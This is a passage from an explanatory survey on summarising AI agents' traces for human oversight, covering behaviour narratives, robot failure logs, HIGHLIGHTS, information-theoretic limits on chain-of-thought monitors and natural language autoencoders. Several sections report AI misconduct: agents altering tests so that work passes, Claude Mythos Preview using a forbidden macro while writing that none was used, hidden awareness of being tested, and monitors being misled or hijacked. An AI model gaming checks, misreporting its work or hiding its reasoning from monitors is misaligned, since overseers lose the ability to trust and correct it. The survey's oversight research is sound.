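A keyframe shows what was on the screen but not what the agent did to put it there. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with "behaviour narratives". For each step, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) receives the action and screenshots from before and after it. For clicks and drags, the later screenshot comes 3 seconds after the action so that slow pages have time to respond.

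The software also marks the pointer's position on the first image and adds an enlarged crop of the area around that position from the second image. This helps when, for example, an agent acts as if it has pressed Save but the click missed. The model then describes what changed. The finished narrative contains the first screenshot, the changes relevant to the task, and the last screenshot.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used these narratives to pick the best of ten attempts at the same task. Their agent, running on GPT-5 Mini, succeeded in 49.8% of tasks on average. When a judge model chose between attempts using the narratives, the success rate rose to 60.2%. It was 56.8% when the judge used a separate caption for each screenshot. Summaries of three to six sentences per run raised it to 55.0%, half the improvement that narratives gave. Screenshots without any text gave 56.0%, but they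 were at a disadvantage because the judge could take only 50 images in total, or five per attempt.

The narratives can still get small details wrong. In one case, a user asked for a photo with more vibrant colours and the agent set the vibrancy to −17.0. The model missed the minus sign and wrote that the agent had set it to 17.0, which made a failure look like a success. Such misreadings caused 8 of the 12 wrong choices that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute to their method. In a preliminary study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked computer-use traces also missed small but important errors.

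The judge made another error when work done by code left little to see in the images. The task was to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one attempt, a program hid the rows in a single step and the agent confirmed it. In the other, the agent failed to notice that the program had worked and started again by hand. The judge preferred this second attempt because its narrative was longer and more convincing. A good summary of an agent that uses both code and the screen has to combine the command log with the images.

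An agent can also describe the screen as it works. In Li and Shi's system, the model writes a short note about anything new on the screen each time it chooses an action, and the notes stay in its context after older images are removed. Adding them raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 64% to 82%. An overseer could use these notes as a ready-made summary, but the agent being supervised writes them, and it writes about what its task requires. When the task was to count reviews containing the word "excellent", the model recorded one customer's name, rating, and comments on delivery and packaging, and noted that the word was absent. An overseer could not rely on such a note to mention an unrelated security warning.

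### Camera video and robots' accounts of their work

The person responsible for a robot usually wants to know what went wrong in the physical world, when it happened, and whether anyone was in danger. The robot's record includes sound, joint positions and forces as well as camera video. The video has no clicks or commands that divide it neatly into steps.

Researchers have often used the same hierarchical approach for video as for books. Islam, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Video ReCap*, trained a model on first-person recordings of activities such as cooking, gardening and shopping. The model first writes captions for clips of a few seconds, such as "C closes the tap", where C is the person wearing the camera. It then uses these captions to describe segments of a few minutes, and finally uses the segment descriptions to summarise the whole video. At the two higher levels, it also receives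 a sparse sample of visual information from the video.

Returning to the source video improved the summaries. On a standard measure of similarity to human-written summaries, the model scored 28.1 with both the video and the lower-level text, 25.6 with the video alone and 23.2 with the text alone. This matches Ou and Lapata's findings for long documents.

Summaries of long videos are heavily compressed. In the data that Islam and colleagues used, the average clip lasted just under a second and had a caption of 7.7 words, while the average full video lasted 28 minutes and had a summary of 26 words. If the clips ran without gaps, the captions for that video would total nearly 14,000 words, more than 500 times the length of the summary. A cup slipping from a robot's gripper might fill one caption out of about 1,780. Islam and colleagues show one case where their model's summary omitted important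 events and repeated words.

Video ReCap used the small language model GPT-2 and needed training on thousands of human-written summaries. Newer systems still describe the images first and then reason over the descriptions, but they can prompt a general-purpose vision-language model to do both. Behaviour narratives and Li and Shi's notes are examples of this approach applied to computer screens.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) adapts hierarchical summaries to explain robots' failures. The system turns the sensor record into text that lists the objects in view, their positions relative to each other, and any sounds it recognises. It then picks out the moments when these relative positions change, a notable sound occurs, or the robot finishes a subgoal. A shorter summary describes the scene at the end of each subgoal. To explain a failure, a language model searches the shorter summary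 for a subgoal with the wrong outcome, then looks for the cause in the more detailed record of events.

Suppose a robot should have put a cup on a tray. The short summary might record that the cup was on the floor at the end of that subgoal, and the detailed events might include the cup leaving the gripper and a crash a second later. Choosing moments by changes in the relations between objects helps here, because a falling cup can change few pixels. But if the object detector never recognised the puddle that made the robot slip, the explanation can't include it.

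A robot that operates for months also needs to answer questions about its past, such as "Where did you leave the screwdriver on Tuesday?" Bärmann and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization Using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, store the record as a tree, with detailed sensor data at the bottom and increasingly general descriptions above it. To answer a question, a language model starts near the top and opens the branches that seem relevant. The answer can therefore be much more detailed than any summary of the robot's whole history. But the model is unlikely to look for a near-collision in a branch labelled "tidied the workshop" unless the person has asked about collisions.

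### Choosing scenes from an agent's play

People often want to know how an agent that plays games or acts in simulations generally behaves, and whether it is safe to let it act alone. A single run is not enough to tell them this, and much of any run is dull. Policy summarisation uses a small selection of an agent's behaviour to try to convey its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) proposed showing people short clips from the moments when the agent's choice matters most.

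Many agents trained by reinforcement learning estimate an action value, Q(s, a), for each action a available in a state s. This is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. HIGHLIGHTS defines the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst of these values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a in state s.

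Here are three invented states from Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player. Eating a power pellet lets the player eat ghosts for a short time.

| State | Action values | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | left 410, right 404 | 410 − 404 = 6 |
| Junction near a power pellet | up 520, left 480, right 455 | 520 − 455 = 65 |
| Ghost immediately to the right | left 390, right 40 | 390 − 40 = 350 |

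In the corridor, both directions are nearly equally good, so watching the agent there reveals little. HIGHLIGHTS would show the encounter with the ghost if the summary had room for one clip, and would add the junction if it had room for two.

In the experiments, the program ran each agent through 50 games and kept the five most important states, replacing the least important of them whenever it found a more important one. Each important state was shown in a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one, and a minimum gap kept the clips from overlapping. The five clips could still all show near-identical escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

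Amir and Amir tested the basic version with 40 online participants. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. A correct choice earned a 10-cent bonus. Every participant saw three types of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from the recording, which are what someone would see by watching from the start until they ran out of time.

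The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. The opening clips were especially misleading in the comparison that should have been easiest, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game. Watching the first few minutes of a run may therefore be worse than watching randomly chosen minutes.

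In a second experiment, with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair of agents. The diverse variant improved on the basic one only when participants compared the two weakest agents, and they often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker one. Participants' confidence didn't reliably show whether they were right. In the first experiment, when they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more certain. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

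The importance score has two weaknesses that matter for oversight. First, an option the agent would never take can change how states rank. Suppose the game also let the player quit, with a value of 0. The corridor would then score 410, the junction 520 and the ghost encounter 390, so the most dangerous state would now rank last. Second, the score depends on the agent's own estimates. In the original game, a badly trained agent might value running into the ghost at 385 and running away at 390. The encounter would then score only 5, so HIGHLIGHTS would be unlikely to show the situation the agent has misunderstood. Amir and Amir acknowledge both problems and suggest, among other remedies, combining importance scores from several agents.

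Another limitation of HIGHLIGHTS is that it summarises each agent separately, so the clips may show two agents in quite different situations, which makes them harder to compare. Later methods look for situations in which the two would act differently. *Summarizing agent strategies*, by Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, sets out a broader framework that treats summarisation as a collaboration between agents and people. That seems sensible for oversight, since a person may care about a situation the agent assigns no importance.

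The original score is hard to apply to agents built on language models because they don't normally estimate a value for every possible action. Another model could estimate how much was at stake at each step, but the summary would then depend on that model's judgement.

### Images that a model crops or generates while reasoning

Some vision-language models can enlarge part of an image while they reason and continue from the crop. An overseer needs to know whether the crop contains the evidence for the answer and whether the model used it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) check the first in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, using GPT-4o as the judge. They test relevance by asking GPT-4o whether the crops support the model's answer. They test sufficiency by having GPT-4o answer the question from the crops alone and comparing the result with the correct answer.

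A crop that shows only a cyclist's wheels fails both tests if the question is what colour the cyclist's helmet is. A summariser could use the same tests to choose which crops to show an overseer. Neither test can establish that a crop influenced the answer. When Liu and colleagues replaced the crops with the wrong parts of the image, the models' accuracy barely changed. A summariser can therefore report that the model enlarged the top left corner and then answered "red", but not that the crop led to the answer.

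Other systems generate new images in stages. In *Chain-of-Image Generation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits a request into simple instructions, each about one object or detail. An image model follows them in order, editing the previous picture at each step. The overseer can read the instructions as captions and see where a mistake first appeared. But the language model writes them before the pictures exist, so they describe the intended pictures and may not match the results.

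Kim and colleagues have another model check whether the requested item is present at each step. They also change an instruction, for example from a red bowl to a blue one, and check whether the change lasts until the final image. These checks might miss an addition that nobody requested, such as a company's logo on the bowl, because the picture would still contain a blue bowl. Since each instruction is supposed to leave everything else unchanged, a summariser could compare consecutive images and report any difference that the instruction doesn't explain.

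## What theory says about lost information

A crop, a caption and a merged summary are all reduced versions of a source. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, describes the limits on what an overseer can learn from any of them.

### The data processing inequality

Let Y be a fact that the overseer wants to know but can't see directly, such as whether an agent cheated. Let T be the trace, and let S be a summary that the summariser makes from T and nothing else. The data processing inequality is then:

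I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;T)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds. An ideal reader can't learn more about Y from the summary than from the trace, however capable the summariser is. The two sides are equal if the summary keeps everything in the trace that bears on Y, which sometimes takes only a single sentence.

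Suppose a coding agent alters a test without good reason in half of its runs, as in the postage example, and the trace always shows it. T then carries one bit of information about Y. If the summariser mentions the alteration in 60% of the runs that contain one, and never mentions one in a clean run, S carries only about 0.40 bits. A summary that mentions an alteration is always correct, but when a summary mentions none, there is still a 29% chance that the run contains one. An ideal reader does best to treat runs without a mention as clean, and so judges 80% of all runs correctly.

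The condition that S comes only from T is important. General knowledge of software tests can help a summariser explain step 23 better, but it adds no information about this particular run. If the summariser also looks up the current postage tariff, it has a second source, and its report may include information about the price that is not in the trace.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive related limits for monitors that read a chain of thought, Z, along with the prompt, X. They define the uplift δ as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees both, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt, and show that:

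0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

The term I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the chain of thought (Z) gives about Y beyond the prompt (X). Anwar and colleagues do not discuss summaries, but a summary can replace the chain of thought as Z in this bound. Information here is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so a summary that adds 0.005 nats about Y can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

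They also calculate the least information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy on a yes-or-no question with even odds. It needs 0.119 bits for 70%, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. The 0.40 bits from the summariser above are therefore too few for any reader to reach 90% accuracy. A summary can be good enough for a rough impression but contain far too little information for a reliable decision.

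### Why a reader may still do better with less

The inequality applies to an ideal reader, who takes in every line and draws every correct inference. Overseers have limited time. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, three of which are decisive, and an overseer reads 50 steps at random. The chance of missing all three is:

(950/1,000) × (949/999) × (948/998) ≈ 0.857

So the overseer finds at least one decisive step about 14% of the time. The overseer would need to check a little over 200 steps for an even chance of finding one, and about 630 for a 95% chance.

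If half of the runs contain three such steps and the rest contain none, an overseer who samples 50 steps and assumes a run is clean unless they find one will be right about 57% of the time. The same overseer would be right 80% of the time using the summaries described above. The trace contains two and a half times as much information about Y as the summary, but this overseer learns more about Y from the summary.

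The comparison is somewhat unfair to the overseer, since people search for suspicious words and check how a run ended rather than reading at random. It also assumes that they read the whole summary and understand what it mentions. But random reading does have the advantage of giving every step the same chance of being read, whereas a summariser that rates test edits as unimportant will probably omit them in run after run.

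Anwar and colleagues formalise the limited reader with a measure of usable information from Xu and colleagues (2020). It starts with a class of possible readers, V, such as all monitors built on a certain model:

I_V(Y;Z|X) = lowest expected loss from X alone − lowest expected loss from X and Z

Loss is a penalty for poor predictions of Y, and each lowest loss is the one achieved by the best reader in V. Usable information is therefore how much Z helps the best reader predict Y. It need not obey the data processing inequality, because a computation can bring out information that the readers could not extract themselves.

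In their framework, Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that reads the output does at least as well as one that reads the chain of thought. They note, however, that earlier experiments found the chain of thought more useful in some cases. For example, a monitor may miss a cheat in 300 lines of tangled code but easily understand "I'll hard-code the two expected values". A summary could similarly make a trace easier to understand, and automated monitors have done better with less input in some experiments.

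Adding material to a chain of thought never hurts an ideal monitor, but it can make the text harder for a limited monitor to interpret.

The framework divides a practical monitor's errors into two types. An information gap occurs when the monitor misinterprets what the reasoning implies about the agent's output. For example, it might read "align the expected value" without inferring that the agent is about to rewrite a test. An elicitation error occurs when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it were told exactly what the agent did, perhaps because it doesn't classify rewriting a test as cheating. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to dominate for current models, which have a limited ability to hide meaning in their reasoning. They cite monitors misled by an agent's rationalisations or hijacked by instructions planted in the text. A summariser might help such a monitor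 by removing the rationalisation, or mislead it further by presenting the rationalisation as fact.

If agents do learn to reason in a private code, the information gap could become the larger problem. In theory, using the agent's own model as the monitor removes this gap, because it predicts the agent's outputs exactly as the agent would. By the same logic, that model might be the best at interpreting the trace for a summary, but it might not report what it found.

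### Compressing for a decision

What a good summary keeps depends on how one measures the loss. General compression aims to let the reader reconstruct as much of the original as possible, so the loss might be the share of steps the reader can't recover. For an overseer who has to accept or reject a piece of code, the loss should instead be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The two measures rank these summaries of the 40-step postage run in opposite order.

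| Summary | Share of steps lost | Overseer's decision | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes every step except step 23 | 1/40 = 0.025 | Accepts the faulty code | 1 |
| Describes only step 23 | 39/40 = 0.975 | Rejects it | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues make a similar distinction by splitting what a chain of thought reveals about the output, O:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

The first term on the right is information about the property the monitor cares about, and the second is everything else the reasoning reveals about the output. A chain of thought may reveal the agent's choice of functions, variable names and file layout, but nothing about whether the code cheats. The paper therefore concludes that a link between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A general summary could preserve most of the second term and lose the first.

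Some wrong decisions are worse than others. Suppose releasing a wrong price does 20 times as much harm as holding back good code for an unnecessary check. If p is the probability that the price is wrong, holding the code is better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). Evidence that raises the probability from 1% to 6% should therefore change the decision, even though the code is still probably fine. A summary that reports only what probably happened would omit this evidence. So hedges and passing doubts in a chain of thought can change the right decision, even if they usually turn out to be unfounded.

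The most compressed summary for a decision is a single word, "accept" or "reject". If the summariser is always right, the decision loss is zero. But the summariser has then made the decision, and the overseer cannot check it. The word is also useless for a different decision, such as whether to let the agent work unsupervised next week. A summary for human oversight therefore has to contain more than the decision requires, including some evidence for it and some information that may matter for later questions.

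### How good averages hide losses

If each level of a three-level summary keeps a detail with probability 0.98, instead of the 0.9 assumed earlier, the detail reaches the final report with probability 0.98³, or 0.941. The summary then loses about one detail in 17, which seems tolerable.

But 0.98 may be an average over prominent and inconspicuous details. If 95% of details are prominent and the summariser always keeps them, but it keeps the other 5% only 60% of the time, it keeps 98% of all details at the first level. An inconspicuous detail with the same 60% chance at each of the three levels reaches the final report only 22% of the time. An agent's one-line edit to a test is much more likely to be inconspicuous than prominent.

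Averages over traces can be even more misleading. For example, 100 of 10,000 traces might contain a decisive detail. A summariser could miss all 100 details but summarise the other 9,900 traces perfectly. If a rater marks each summary as complete or incomplete, the average completeness score is 99%, although the summariser failed in every case where the overseer needed it.

A second summariser might catch all 100 decisive details but leave something relevant out of 2% of its ordinary summaries. It would have 9,802 complete summaries and score 98%. Anyone who chose between the two on the pooled score would pick the first, which is useless. Reporting completeness separately for traces that contain a decisive detail would fix this. Anthropic's completeness ratings for its monitoring summaries need the same breakdown before they can support a conclusion about rare problems.

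A random check of finished summaries is unlikely to include enough of these traces. An evaluator who checks 200 summaries against their traces should expect only two of the traces to contain a decisive detail, and has a 13% chance of getting none. Planting known details in test traces avoids this problem, although planted details may be easier to notice than natural ones.

### The 2022 debate about inner monologue

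The chain of thought can be seen as a summary of the model's internal computation, which plays the role of T. The 2022 forum post *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* proposed getting language models to write out a monologue about their decisions and then making sure that the decisions followed from it. The first commenter objected that words "only trace real thoughts", and a long argument followed.

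The defence of inner monologue seems to have come from Jacob Cannell, who has also written that monitoring the inner monologue of AI agents will be important for security and control. It ran as follows:

1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities, must be able to use human language.
2. Language is a compressed account of internal states, so part of the system will be devoted to turning its computations into text.
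3. The system will therefore probably have an inner monologue, which is "the highest level abstract summary" of its thought.
4. A summary naturally leaves things out. Developers can train auxiliary models to zoom in on any moment of thought when the extra detail is worth the cost.
5. Some highly capable people think with an inner monologue, so it can't be much of a handicap. That makes it a cheap safety feature.

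The main critic was John Wentworth, who had supervised the team behind the proposal. He objected to the second step, arguing that a system can produce language when it needs to speak without continuously translating its thoughts into text. The defence then shifted to the weaker claim that thought is "summarizable rather than summarized". Wentworth replied that people have enormous difficulty putting many parts of their thinking into words, and that much of it therefore doesn't even seem summarisable.

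He objected to the third step, saying that a monologue covers "only a specific narrow slice" of mental activity. He said it does not continuously record mental images, urges or instinctive valuations, and that he could switch his own off at will. Another participant in the *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* discussion could do the same and noticed little difference in ability without it, except on a few kinds of task. The reply to the fifth step was more favorable, accepting that a monologue need not make a system less efficient.

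In a related exchange, another critic objected that people can steer their inner monologue. He said he could think loudly about approved actions while keeping a quieter, more fragmentary line of thought about forbidden ones. He admitted he did this badly, but expected that anyone with a reason to practise would improve quickly.

In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, Cannell argues that a learning system can infer thoughts from language even though language captures only part of them, much as it can infer a three-dimensional scene from flat images. His opponent replies that most thoughts are never put into language.

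The data processing inequality implies that a monologue computed from a system's internal state can't contain more information about the system than the state does. Neither side claimed otherwise, so the inequality doesn't settle their dispute. They disagreed about whether the monologue keeps what an overseer needs and whether other models could recover the rest. In 2022, their evidence was mostly introspection.

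### Turning activations into text

A method published in May 2026 comes close to the auxiliary models in the fourth step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn the activations of Anthropic's Claude models into readable text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works as follows:

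1. Run the model on some text and record its activation at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers.
2. Give that activation to a second copy of the model, the verbaliser, which writes a description of it.
3. Give only the description to a third copy, the reconstructor, which tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Compare the result with the original. Train the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that make the difference small.

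The verbaliser first learns to summarise the text that led up to the activation, and is then trained on reconstruction. The finished NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% means always guessing the average activation and 100% means perfect reconstruction. The reconstruction loss is a general compression loss, so it rewards descriptions for whatever helps to rebuild the activation, whether or not an overseer would care about it.

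An NLA describes the model's activations rather than summarizing the trace, so the limit I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;T) does not apply to its description. The information in the activations sets the limit instead, and the activations may contain things the model never wrote.

In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and it added a variable to its script stating that no macro had been used. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but nothing the model wrote mentioned this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The descriptions showed signs that the model recognised a test 16% of the time, although it never said so in its writing. The figure was 26% for problems from a well-known coding benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary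 conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

These results support the idea that auxiliary models can describe a moment of thought in more detail. They fit much less well with the claim that the monologue is the top-level summary. If the descriptions are right, the written reasoning left out an idea about misleading a grader, which is a high-level consideration that a summary of thought should contain, not a low-level detail like the processing of edges in an image.

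The results also count against the strongest form of the opposing view, that activations are beyond description in ordinary language. Another model can recover most of their variance from a paragraph of text. Reconstruction became only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, which is evidence against the verbaliser passing information to the reconstructor in a private code. Reconstruction became much worse when they condensed each description to two or three sentences, so summarising the descriptions loses a good deal of information.

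Experiments that edited the descriptions provide further support. In one, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but mentioned that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. When they used the method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", it worked only about half the time.

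An NLA's descriptions can also include invented details. One described a text about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated points. This advice is sensible but hard to apply to oversight, because a decisive detail is often specific and may appear only once.

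Computation also limits how much of a trace can be examined in detail. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript. At 300 tokens per activation, a trace of one million tokens would produce 300 million tokens of description, which another model would have to summarise. To measure the model's awareness of being tested, the researchers instead sampled 50 tokens at random from its responses in each transcript. This works well for a suspicion that lasts through much of a run. If the relevant thought is present at only one token in 1,000, a sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including it.

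Even with these limits, the tool has been useful in audits. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and had an automated auditor look for it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for examining activations. It still failed at least 85% of the time with an NLA, although the motivation affected dozens of the model's behaviours, and a single altered price would be harder to find.

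Errors about the input are easy to catch, since anyone can compare the description with the original text. There is no equivalent record of what the model suspected or intended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether making the test scenarios more realistic would make signs of test awareness less common, and it did. This is good evidence that NLAs track something real across many transcripts, but it can't confirm the description of any one thought.

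## Measured errors in summaries of long texts

The theoretical limits on what a summary can contain don't predict how much a particular summariser will lose. Researchers have measured this mostly on novels, court cases and research papers, which were written for readers and usually make their main points easy to find. A trace is repetitive, mixes abandoned ideas with real decisions, and has no intended reader, so these measurements probably understate how often a summary of a trace would omit something important. A summary's accuracy may be easier to check against a trace than against a novel, because a log records exactly which file an agent changed, while a claim about a character's motives can depend on the whole book.

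### Scoring a summary for accuracy and completeness

To measure accuracy, researchers usually split a summary into single claims and check each one against the source. To measure completeness, they start from a list of points that the summary ought to contain:

accuracy = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

completeness = required points found in the summary ÷ all required points

In the first section's example, an agent that pays an office's bills found two invoices with the same number and amount but different bank accounts, guessed that the newer one was a correction, and paid it. A summary might read: "The folder held 14 files. Two had the same invoice number, so the agent opened both and paid the newer one. The payment went through." The overseer has to decide whether to ask the bank to stop the payment.

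| Claim in the summary | Supported by the trace? | Point the overseer needs | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder held 14 files | Yes | Which invoice the agent paid | Yes |
| Two files had the same invoice number | Yes | Whether the payment went through | Yes |
| The agent opened both and paid the newer one | Yes | The invoices named different bank accounts | No |
| The payment went through | Yes | The agent only guessed that the newer one was a correction | No |

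The summary scores 4/4 for accuracy and 2/4 for completeness. Adding the guess would raise completeness to 3/4, but the overseer still wouldn't know about the second bank account, which is the best reason to suspect fraud. A checklist that weights every point equally can't show that this omission matters more.

Accuracy scores also depend on how strict the checker is. The judging instructions in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) allow reasonable conclusions drawn from the text, while those in *Averaging Bias* (2026) require judges to reject unsupported inferences and count doubtful sentences as unfaithful. A summary sentence such as "The agent fixed the tests" might pass under the first instructions and fail under the second, so error rates from different studies are hard to compare.

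Omissions are harder to check because the summary contains no passage to inspect, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out. Its method changes one fact in the source and leaves the summary alone. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is, given the original source and given the altered one. In the postage example, a researcher could change the new expected price in the trace from 11.90 to 13.40. A summary that reports the edit to 11.90 should become much less probable, while the probability of one that says only "all 31 tests pass" should hardly change. The paper evaluates the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary covers the chosen fact and the other omits it. The test is clever, but someone has to choose which fact to test for first.

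### Summaries of books and court cases

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the classic study of accuracy in book summaries. The researchers recruited 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, which saved the cost of paying them to read. Because the novels were recent, the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models summarised 26 books by hierarchical merging. The books averaged 121,000 tokens and the summaries about 600. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They also wrote free-form comments on each summary as a whole.

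| Summariser | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% |

The most accurate model left out something readers considered important in about half of its summaries. Among the other models, higher accuracy did not reliably mean fewer omissions. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but readers criticised GPT-4 Turbo for omissions much more often. Mixtral was the least accurate model but tied with GPT-4 on omissions.

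The omission figures are rough. Readers volunteered comments without a checklist, so they may not have mentioned every gap. On the other hand, a summary 200 times shorter than its book has to leave out nearly everything, and readers will disagree about what it should include. Omitting key events is harder to justify, and readers noted this in 33% to 65% of summaries, depending on the model. They also found events in the wrong order in at least a third of each model's summaries. A program could catch many ordering errors in a summary of a trace, because an agent's steps have numbers or timestamps.

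These models are now obsolete, but newer ones still summarize less well than people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, news, recorded talks and European laws. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. Overseers therefore cannot assume that a well-written summary is complete.

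Ratings of this kind show which summaries people think are better, but they don't count errors. Although the raters had the source, someone given a long novel along with six summaries of it is less likely to notice that a summary leaves out a chapter than someone who has already read the book.

Better instructions helped a little. When Liu and colleagues had models list a document's most important claims and the supporting evidence before writing, the human summaries' win rate on informativeness fell from 71% to 66%. When models checked and revised their own drafts, the human summaries' win rate on faithfulness fell from 68% to 64%. The revisions sometimes removed content the model was unsure about, which isn't worth the gain in faithfulness if the overseer needs that content.

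Court cases allow a more direct test of completeness because researchers can list what any summary should include, such as the remedy a party wants. *Gavel* (2026) applied a checklist to summaries by 12 models and found that their main failure was giving too little specific information. Three models that accept a million tokens (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) scored 4 to 11 points lower as cases grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. On long cases, people wrote summaries of about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote only 500 to 800. Some omissions may therefore come from brevity, and asking for longer summaries would be easy to try.

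### How well model judges find errors

Careful human checking is expensive. Each reader in the 2024 book study spent about 11 hours on the five summaries of a book and received $200. A 2025 survey, *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, still describes human evaluation as the best standard for testing automatic measures, but human labels contain mistakes. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), two graduate students labelled summaries sentence by sentence, and the researchers flagged a label as a possible error whenever any of five model judges disagreed with it.

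Model judges are much cheaper, but Kim and colleagues found them unreliable at identifying false claims. They tested the judges on 723 claims about seven books, and readers had marked 69 of those claims as unfaithful. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, had an F1 score of 58.2 out of 100 on the unfaithful claims. F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of real errors that it flags. About half of the unfaithful claims in the wider study could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, which helps explain the difficulty.

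GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.6 on judging unfaithful claims when given the whole book, but only 25.9 when given just the short passages that human readers had cited as evidence. A passage that is enough evidence for someone who knows the whole book may not be enough for a judge given only that passage. Source links in a trace could have the same problem, so a checker needs the surrounding steps as well as the linked one.

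Newer models are better at judging summaries. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound summaries of novels from ones with errors, many of which the researchers had inserted deliberately. Half of the 600 test summaries were sound, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 78.5% on texts of about 16,000 tokens and 74.0% at 100,000. Between the same lengths, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67.0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 78.5% to 83.0%. Accuracy therefore doesn't always fall as texts get longer, although the 100,000-token test had only 100 summaries. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

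A score of 83% is less useful when errors are rare. Suppose a judge classifies 83% of faulty summaries and 83% of sound ones correctly, and 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an error. The judge will flag about 42 faulty summaries and 162 sound ones, so only about one in five flagged summaries will contain an error. It will also miss about eight faulty summaries.

Model judges seem to agree with people more often when they compare summaries. In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, they agreed with the human majority on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality they rated. That is good enough to rank summarisers over many documents, but it doesn't establish that a judge would notice one bank account missing from a summary.

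### Where a fact appears in the source

Models tend to use information from the beginning and end of a long input more reliably than information from the middle. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes the standard evidence, which comes from question-answering tests on long inputs. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when the answer was in the middle.

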